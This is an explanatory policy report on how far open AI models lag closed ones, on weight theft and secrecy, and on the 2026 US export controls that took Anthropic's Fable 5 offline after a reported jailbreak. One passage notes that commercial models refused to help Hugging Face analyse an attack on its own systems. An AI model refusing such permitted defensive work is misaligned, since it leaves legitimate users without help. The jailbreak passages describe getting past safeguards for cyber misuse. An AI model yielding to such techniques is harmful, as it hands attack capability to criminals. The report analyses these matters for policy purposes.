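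*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two recent Anthropic models. On a private CAISI benchmark that asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 passed 42 percent of the hidden tests, Opus 4.8 passed 61 percent, and Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview passed 80 percent. The three models scored nearly the same on public tests of school mathematics and graduate-level science. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

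Scores on the public tests are close to the maximum, which makes it hard for any leader to pull away. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines whether cheap open models will keep up with expensive closed ones, and discusses earlier work in which the two converge on benchmarks whose scores level off. When scores are capped at 100 percent, all models eventually get close to the cap, whatever happens to the underlying difference in ability. A forecast that open models will catch up should therefore rest on tests without such a ceiling.

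### Cyber tasks

Governments worry especially about open models that can hack. In July 2026 the UK's AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The researchers gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from what a data analyst might manage to what requires ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The researchers then tested the models in simulated computer networks. The main one resembles a company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse in the network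 than a second-tier closed model that was seven months older.

AISI therefore put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few. It also made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its results cover only hacking, not other areas such as biology.

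AISI also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Later results partly support this. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21 percent of the available points and Mythos Preview 57 percent on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a newer open model beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was still far behind the American leaders on exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, bases its estimate on the best open model, GLM-5.3, and Epoch's own cyber index. The gap may well have widened after April, but the AISI and Epoch figures cannot establish this because they come from different tests. Lyptus Research measured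 a lag of about 5.7 months on 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

A model half a year behind the leader can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 study in which researchers used GLM-5.3 against Firefox. Mozilla, the browser's maker, publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Safety depends on whether a model passes some dangerous level of capability, and a follower can pass it even when the leader is far ahead.

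### What the lag figures leave out

A release-date lag differs from the time a government gains by keeping something secret. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag from the time a capable attacker needs to find an adequate substitute by any route, and from the time until an actual attack or defence. An attacker might use a closed model through a stolen account on the day it comes out, while a less organised one might take months to get any use from an open model already on the internet.

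The figures also do not isolate the effect of secrecy. Open-weight developers lag because of a combination of company secrecy about how the leading models are trained, export controls on chips, and unequal spending. A new government wall would add to that lag, but today's lag does not show by how much.

A follower can also be only days behind a leader but much less capable, if the leader has just made a big jump. On the day that Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, the leaders had just released much stronger models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the same Kimi model 47 points on a widely used index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

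A secure wall around a company's model weights preserves whatever lead the company has, which is currently several months and possibly more than half a year on cyber tasks. A wall around its training methods preserves only the part of that lead that comes from the methods.

### How fast training methods improve and spread

The best-known estimate of progress in training comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, and found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

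At this rate, the hypothetical tenfold improvement in training amounts to 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months of average progress, with a plausible range of about 17 to 46 months. A company that kept such a method perfectly secret would hold a large advantage. But the estimate is an average for a whole field that mostly published its results, and it cannot be used to predict how soon a rival would find this particular method. It also stops in 2023, covers only text prediction and cannot include methods that nobody published.

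A more recent comparison suggests that the computing power needed to match earlier models has kept falling. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scores 148.2 and Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier, scores 147.4, a statistical tie. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a ninetieth of the computing power used for Grok 4. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, xAI may have used its chips wastefully, and Moonshot may have learned from the outputs of other companies' models. Even so, a ninetyfold difference is too big to come entirely from bad estimates, and it weakens the case for any plan that relies on chips alone to preserve a lead.

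Direct measurements of rediscovery are rare. The clearest case in AI is the "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, but hid its full reasoning and said little about its training. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with its weights and a paper describing how it had used reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for correct answers) to produce this behaviour. The Corson panel thought the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists, and o1 is a good example.

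DeepSeek is still only one case, and an ambiguous one. It had published related work in early 2024, so it had earlier work to build on. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek's researchers later wrote that they had not done so deliberately.

Secrets have lasted much longer in other fields. British cryptographers had four to six years before academics matched their main ideas, and IBM's secret method of attacking ciphers held for about 16. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of some 200 attacks on software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Outsiders found about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a year. But software has a great many flaws, and two searchers seldom look in the same place, whereas the leading AI companies are all trying to solve the same few problems and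 can watch each other's results improve. Training secrets are therefore more likely to be short-lived than these older numbers suggest, at least when a product reveals that the secret exists. A method that only makes training cheaper reveals much less.

### Copying through outputs

A rival can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights or training code. In distillation, a developer sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the White House accused China in April 2026 of "industrial-scale" distillation of American systems. In February, Anthropic had alleged that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains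 their progress, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter rules. The number of messages also does not measure how much the copiers gained.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters at first thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had closed little of the gap on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

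Two years later, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, further trained a strong open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on only 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. With a simple technique that extended its reasoning, the model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics.

The two results are compatible because Alibaba's model already contained a great deal of mathematical knowledge and mostly needed training in how to use it. The early copies lacked that knowledge, and a modest number of answers could not supply it. Distillation therefore works best for developers who already have a good model, the rivals American officials worry about most. It probably shortens a serious competitor's lag, but it cannot turn a weak developer into a serious competitor.

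Distillation also cannot pass on abilities that the original model does not show in its outputs. The Decoder offers this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 trails so far on exploits. The explanation is plausible if closed models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave copiers few examples to learn from, but the test results alone cannot confirm it.

Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that American developers were hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users, while the Commerce Department was making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. It said China's lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. These measures are only a partial test of secrecy, because both restrictions arrived together. If the lag does grow, no one will be able to tell how much of the change comes from the chips and how much from the lack of good examples to train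 on.

American companies keep even their older models closed partly because they fear that others will copy them through distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Developers who want a model they can run themselves then turn to Chinese ones.

### An illustration: four months or eight

Suppose, for illustration, that the longest task a model can complete doubles in length every four months, and that the follower can now complete tasks that take a person ten hours. (Lyptus Research measured a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024.)

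| | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task for the leader | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| Leader's task length compared with the follower's | 2 times | 4 times |
| Months until the follower reaches the leader's present level, at the same pace | 4 | 8 |
| The same, if the follower doubles only every eight months | 8 | 16 |

The longer lead is worth twice as much to someone who needs time, such as a bank that wants to fix its software before criminals get a similar model. It is worth more than twice as much to someone who wants superiority, because the leader's advantage in task length grows from 10 hours to 30. Slower progress would shrink the gain in superiority. If task length doubled only once a year, an eight-month lead would make the leader's tasks about 1.6 times as long as the follower's.

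The last two rows correspond to the distinction that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) draws between calendar lag and catch-up time. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. Catch-up time can be much longer than calendar lag if the follower makes slow progress on its own, but it can be shorter than the last row of the table if the follower keeps learning from what the leader has already done.

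The same paper models the follower's progress as the sum of its own research and what it learns from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. Secrecy about methods reduces δ. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the leader gains a quarter of a doubling per month and the follower gains an eighth from its own research. The gap stops growing when the follower learns another eighth per month from the leader, which happens when δ times the gap equals 1/8. If δ is 1/8, the gap settles at one doubling, which is a four-month lead. If secrecy cuts δ to 1/16, the gap eventually settles at two doublings, or eight months.

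The lead would grow slowly, which matters for policy. Starting from four months, it would reach only about six months after a full year of the stricter secrecy. All of these speeds are invented, and the result also depends on the secrecy not slowing the leader's own research, which is the assumption most open to doubt.

### Theft and the security of weights

The standard reference on theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND. It catalogues 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professionals who attack many targets at once, and level 3 stops criminal gangs and most disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level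 5 should withstand their top-priority operations, which might involve a thousand specialists and a budget of a billion dollars. The researchers thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies.

The levels are expert judgements about hypothetical attackers, because nobody can run controlled trials with real intelligence services such as Russia's. They have still given companies a common vocabulary. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated ones. The White House evidently thinks there is more to do. According to GovExec, a presidential memo of June 2026 told defence and intelligence officials to work with companies on protecting models.

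One of Anthropic's measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. This protects weights unusually well because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Over a connection limited to ten megabits per second, copying it would take more than nine days, which would give an alert security team time to notice. The same limit would not protect a training method that can be described in an email.

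No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of its best model. The known leaks of weights came through people with legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model on request, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared privately. According to 2024 press reports, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read discussions of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

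The best-documented theft concerned methods and equipment. Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 1,000 internal files describing the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains its AI models. He copied them into the notes application on his laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. Google discovered the theft only in late 2023, after further uploads. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

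Ding's case proves that an insider could take a lot of know-how from a wealthy company with a large security staff and go unnoticed for about a year and a half. It doesn't show how often this happens, since only thieves who are caught appear in court, or whether the files helped anyone build a better model. Existing trade secret law was enough to convict him, which gives some support to the view that methods need no new wall. But the conviction came more than three years after the first upload, and a training method could have become obsolete by then.

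### What secrecy orders did to inventors

*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, by the economist Daniel Gross (2019), is the most careful study of the drawbacks of secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 patent applications secret and barred them from applying abroad. The office used these orders most in fields that mattered to the war, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and cancelled nearly all of them when the war ended.

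Because the policy began and ended abruptly, Gross could look for lasting effects. Firms that had received secrecy orders in a field later patented less in it, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after most of the orders ended. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions and made other inventors less likely to build on them. But the policy seems to have achieved its main purpose, because the sensitive technology mostly stayed out of public view.

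The study gives good evidence that even temporary secrecy can push private companies out of a field, but it cannot prove that they invented less in total. Some may have moved to other fields, and some may have kept inventing in the old one without applying for patents, which would look the same in the data as leaving it. The government also chose the fields for their military importance, and demand in those fields changed sharply in 1945. Comparing firms within the same field reduces this problem but does not remove it. The study also cannot weigh the costs of secrecy against its benefits, because no one knows what Germany or Japan would have done with the information.

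The wartime orders applied to firms that wanted patents. An AI company that relies on trade secrets would lose nothing if the government refused it a patent, but it would be badly hurt by an order that stopped it from hiring foreign researchers or selling a product. The wartime evidence about lost commercial use is more worrying for orders of that kind.

A little over 5,100 patent secrecy orders were in force in 2010 and a little over 6,000 in 2022, according to counts that the Federation of American Scientists obtains from the Patent Office. The total grows slowly because agencies keep renewing old orders and add about a hundred new ones in a typical year, out of several hundred thousand applications. The government or its contractors own most of the inventions. The counts show that officials use this power sparingly against private inventors, as they did in the late 1970s. They don't measure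 the cost of each order or how many inventors avoid the Patent Office because of the orders.

### Research under security restrictions

Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, studied the federal registration and security rules for dangerous pathogens. They counted papers and authors in research on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after Congress passed the laws, and compared these with the counts for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules.

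The researchers mostly did not find the damage they expected. After 2002 the number of papers rose, more scientists joined, and collaboration between institutions grew. Authors did leave the restricted fields faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*, an unrestricted pathogen. The most striking change was that each paper on the restricted pathogens cost roughly two to five times as much research money as before the laws.

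The rise in cost is real, but the rules are only one possible cause. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government greatly increased funding for research on these pathogens. A field whose budget suddenly grows several times over will spend some of the money on buildings and equipment, and will probably publish fewer papers per dollar even without security checks. The study is better evidence that a field can survive strict rules on physical samples than it is for any exact estimate of what those rules cost. The rules also left scientists free to publish, so the study is little help in estimating how much classifying ideas would harm research.

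The best evidence on privately held knowledge comes from genetics. Around 2000, the company Celera raced a public project to sequence the human genome, and for up to two years it controlled the data on genes the public project had not yet reached. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared those genes with ones whose data had been public from the start. Celera's genes led to about 20 to 30 percent less subsequent research and product development. Scientists could get the data only on Celera's terms, and the gap persisted after the data became public. Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with, though Williams checked for this and found little sign of it.

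No one has yet measured the equivalent for AI, and the evidence is anecdotal. One recent case involves the kind of defender that closed models are supposed to protect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, sought help analysing the traces of a live attack on its systems. The commercial models it tried refused, apparently because they could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, running on its own machines.

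## Controls on frontier models tried in 2025 and 2026

The US government has no general power to make a private company's AI research secret. When officials wanted to restrict particular models in 2025 and 2026, they used export law and persuasion. Their first attempt, a rule on model weights, never took effect. In June 2026 an export order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for nearly three weeks. Since then the government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements with companies, and it has not published the most important ones.

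### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, during President Joe Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule limited sales of advanced chips abroad, but it also put the weights of some AI models on the department's control list for the first time. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. An exception covered many companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries, and the department expected to refuse most licence applications.

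The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, so a developer could escape it by publishing its model's weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, so it would cover a narrower range of models as open models improved. These exemptions were close to the Corson panel's fourth criterion, which allowed restrictions only where an adversary had no other source.

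The threshold would probably have become less useful over time. By Epoch AI's estimates, the rule would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 with a small fraction of the computing power. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but each year it becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that officials promised a replacement without making clear what it would contain or when it would arrive. More than a year later, a Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq still said that the administration had chosen not to enforce the rule. Because nobody had to apply for a licence, the rule provides no evidence about whether licensing weights would work.

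### Executive Order 14409

By spring 2026, officials worried less about a foreign army copying model weights than about anyone with an account using a model to break into computers. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the administration's change of course to that announcement.

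President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Lennett reports that Trump had abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had invited leading AI executives to attend. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the main change was to how long the government could have a new model before other outsiders saw it. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30.

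*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach that level. Developers who choose to take part can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. The 30 days of government access come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer than that.

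The order is also meant to get strong models to people who defend computer systems. It directs the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and it lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should get cybersecurity tools. The delay is supposed to give defenders a head start.

### The letter of 12 June

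On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it for defensive security work.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an "is-informed letter", a notice that tells one company that a named item now needs an export licence. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy, reported that Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter applied until further notice and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Because it included deemed exports, it covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California. (Export law does not count permanent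 residents as foreign persons, so the ban was somewhat narrower than press reports about non-citizens suggested.)

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

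### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg. The most direct public explanation came from an unnamed senior official, who claimed that Anthropic had responded recklessly to concerns about weaknesses in Fable 5 and so damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

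The concern was a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others that Amazon researchers had obtained information useful for cyberattacks from Fable 5. It also relays a report that, four days before the letter, an official at the UK's AI Security Institute said his team had made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. These are second-hand accounts, but Anthropic later confirmed that a report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter.

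The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If someone found a way to remove the safeguards completely, every Fable 5 customer might have that ability. Because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, officials could stop access first and investigate afterwards, which they could not do with an open-weight model.

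This argument does not explain why the letter covered only foreigners, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a Russian one. The most likely explanation is that Commerce had power over exports but not over domestic sales.

### The company's reply

Anthropic complied the same evening but said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company had never promised perfect safeguards. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring, and had started keeping customer data for 30 days to do so. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release anything.

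Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block a dangerous release. It wanted Congress to create a fair, transparent process for such decisions, based on technical facts, and said this action had not followed one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. The company had tested the Amazon findings on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Every model tested could do the same, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

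If these results are right, this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. They come from a company with a great deal to lose, though its claim that the safeguards are strong has some outside support. Anthropic says that government testers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The results also don't show how far someone could have gone by working on the same weakness for another month, which is probably what worried officials most. Anthropic replied that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but it expected that people eventually would.

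Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic since February, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California found in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But in a separate suit, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling was about the June letter, so neither confirms the suspicion.

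### Relief, and the length of the shutdown

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's analysis, it dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but did not ease the controls on Fable 5.

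The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense, because a licensing official can approve a short list of named organisations but cannot vet millions of anonymous customers. The partial relief was the part of the June episode closest to a high wall around a small area.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's promises to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide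 staff and computing power for joint research.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence; Anthropic switches off both models |
| 23 June | Legion, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts selected users of Mythos 5; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
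| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The licence requirement lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable for slightly less than 19. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer. Selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back after 14 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) understates the length of the shutdown, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) slightly overstates it at "about three weeks". News Anyway wrongly reported that Fable 5 had returned in mid-June with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew the same claim after finding both models still offline on 22 June.

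Nobody knows whether the shutdown prevented an attack. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and it returned with a fix for one technique that, by Anthropic's account, was harmless. The episode shows that the government can take a hosted model offline worldwide within hours if the developer cooperates. It is weak evidence about a permanent licensing system, because such a system would have published standards, trained staff and time to check customers. It also does not show what would happen if a company refused to obey.

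### A chatbot as an export

Lutnick's letter treated remote access as an export. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. The Commerce Department had held for years that a foreigner who uses software remotely has not received an export, as long as the supplier doesn't hand over the software's source code or the technology behind it. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the department's website when Lutnick wrote the letter.

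The letter also treated the model itself as the controlled item, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only the weights. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name that other item. An answer containing working attack code might fit the definition, but Fable 5 also gives millions of answers about ordinary subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets.

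The letter's legal basis had a further weakness. One of the two provisions it cited lets Commerce require a licence if goods might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used it to control access by every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but it knows of no precedent for such a broad requirement. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and gives Commerce more discretion. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, also called the controls "unprecedented".

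Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let Commerce regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked the power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about an existing power. Attorney General Tom Clark suggested doing so for private atomic data in 1947.

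If Commerce's theory is right, any company that sells AI services to foreigners or employs foreign engineers to run them, not just Anthropic, might need licences. A narrower reading is that the department cared only about a model's ability to attack computers. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a temporary category of the control list to publish a technical description of the models that concern it, which would at least let developers know whether their models were covered.

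Unlike classification, the letter left Anthropic free to publish research about Fable 5 and sorted users by nationality rather than by security clearance. Officials did not use classification, the means of control that NSDD-189 prescribes, though the directive did not cover private commercial products.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion, a start-up in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft court documents. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June the company sued in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order and to block it in the meantime.

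Legion argued that the order went beyond what Congress had authorised and deprived it of a model it had a contractual right to use. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a young AI company can't recover ground it loses to competitors. A court would probably have been sceptical of that claim, since Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. The statutory argument looks stronger. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, said he sued because the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

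Anthropic was not a party to Legion's lawsuit. It had the strongest grounds to sue, but it was negotiating with the people it would have had to sue, and its public statements about them had become notably polite. Legion dropped its case within days of the controls ending (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge ruled on whether a model, or access to one, is an export. The *Progressive* and *Bernstein* cases also ended before the courts settled the main question, because the government backed down in both.

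### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it delayed the broad release by about 12 days and began with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had given to officials. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to "become the long-term default" but thought cooperation was the best way to a wider release. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

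No law required OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress argues that the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so a request from the same officials carried an implicit threat. The think tank calls the result a licensing system "voluntary" in name only, although the June order rules out any mandatory licence. It opposes Trump on most issues, and it cannot know what OpenAI would have done without the Anthropic affair. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, had asked in mid-June whether the ban on foreign users was a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

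The agencies finished the voluntary review framework on time, around 1 August, but the White House declined to publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, though the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

The government has classified its own tests, as the 2009 order on classified information allows. Because the benchmarks are secret, developers cannot tune a model to pass them, and hackers cannot learn from the questions which skills officials fear most. Secret thresholds are harder to defend, because a developer has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. Martin Hellman had the same problem with the NSA in the 1970s.

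Other details come from unnamed sources. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says that open-weight models by American companies are reportedly exempt. A Semafor column cites a Politico report that the review covers only the best American models and leaves out cheaper ones. Exempting open weights protects developers who publish, but it removes the review where it would matter most. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A 30-day review before release is thus the government's only chance to intervene on an open model, whereas it can ask a developer to withdraw a hosted model at any time. For now the exemption probably does little harm, since the best American open models trail the leaders by several months. It would do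 much more harm if an American company published a model at the frontier.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the White House to publish the secret framework, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Companies that have read the rules can plan releases around them, which gives them an advantage over small competitors that haven't. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and now ran an "almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS). Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the approach a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without written rules.

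The Semafor column defends the administration up to a point. It concedes that secret tests do nothing for public confidence, but says there is probably little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. It argues that the framework mainly lets the government see what is coming, and that the government would want to keep information about new ways to attack computers private anyway. This is a good argument for keeping test results secret, but it doesn't explain why the government should conceal which companies have to wait, or for how long.

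The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered, who could read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so both pieces give one person's view. No official version appears to have come out by early December.

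### The companies' own walls

Anthropic restricted Mythos before any official asked it to. Through Project Glasswing, the company gives selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, access to the model for defensive security. Everyone else gets the same underlying model with classifiers that restrict hacking but leave its other abilities available.

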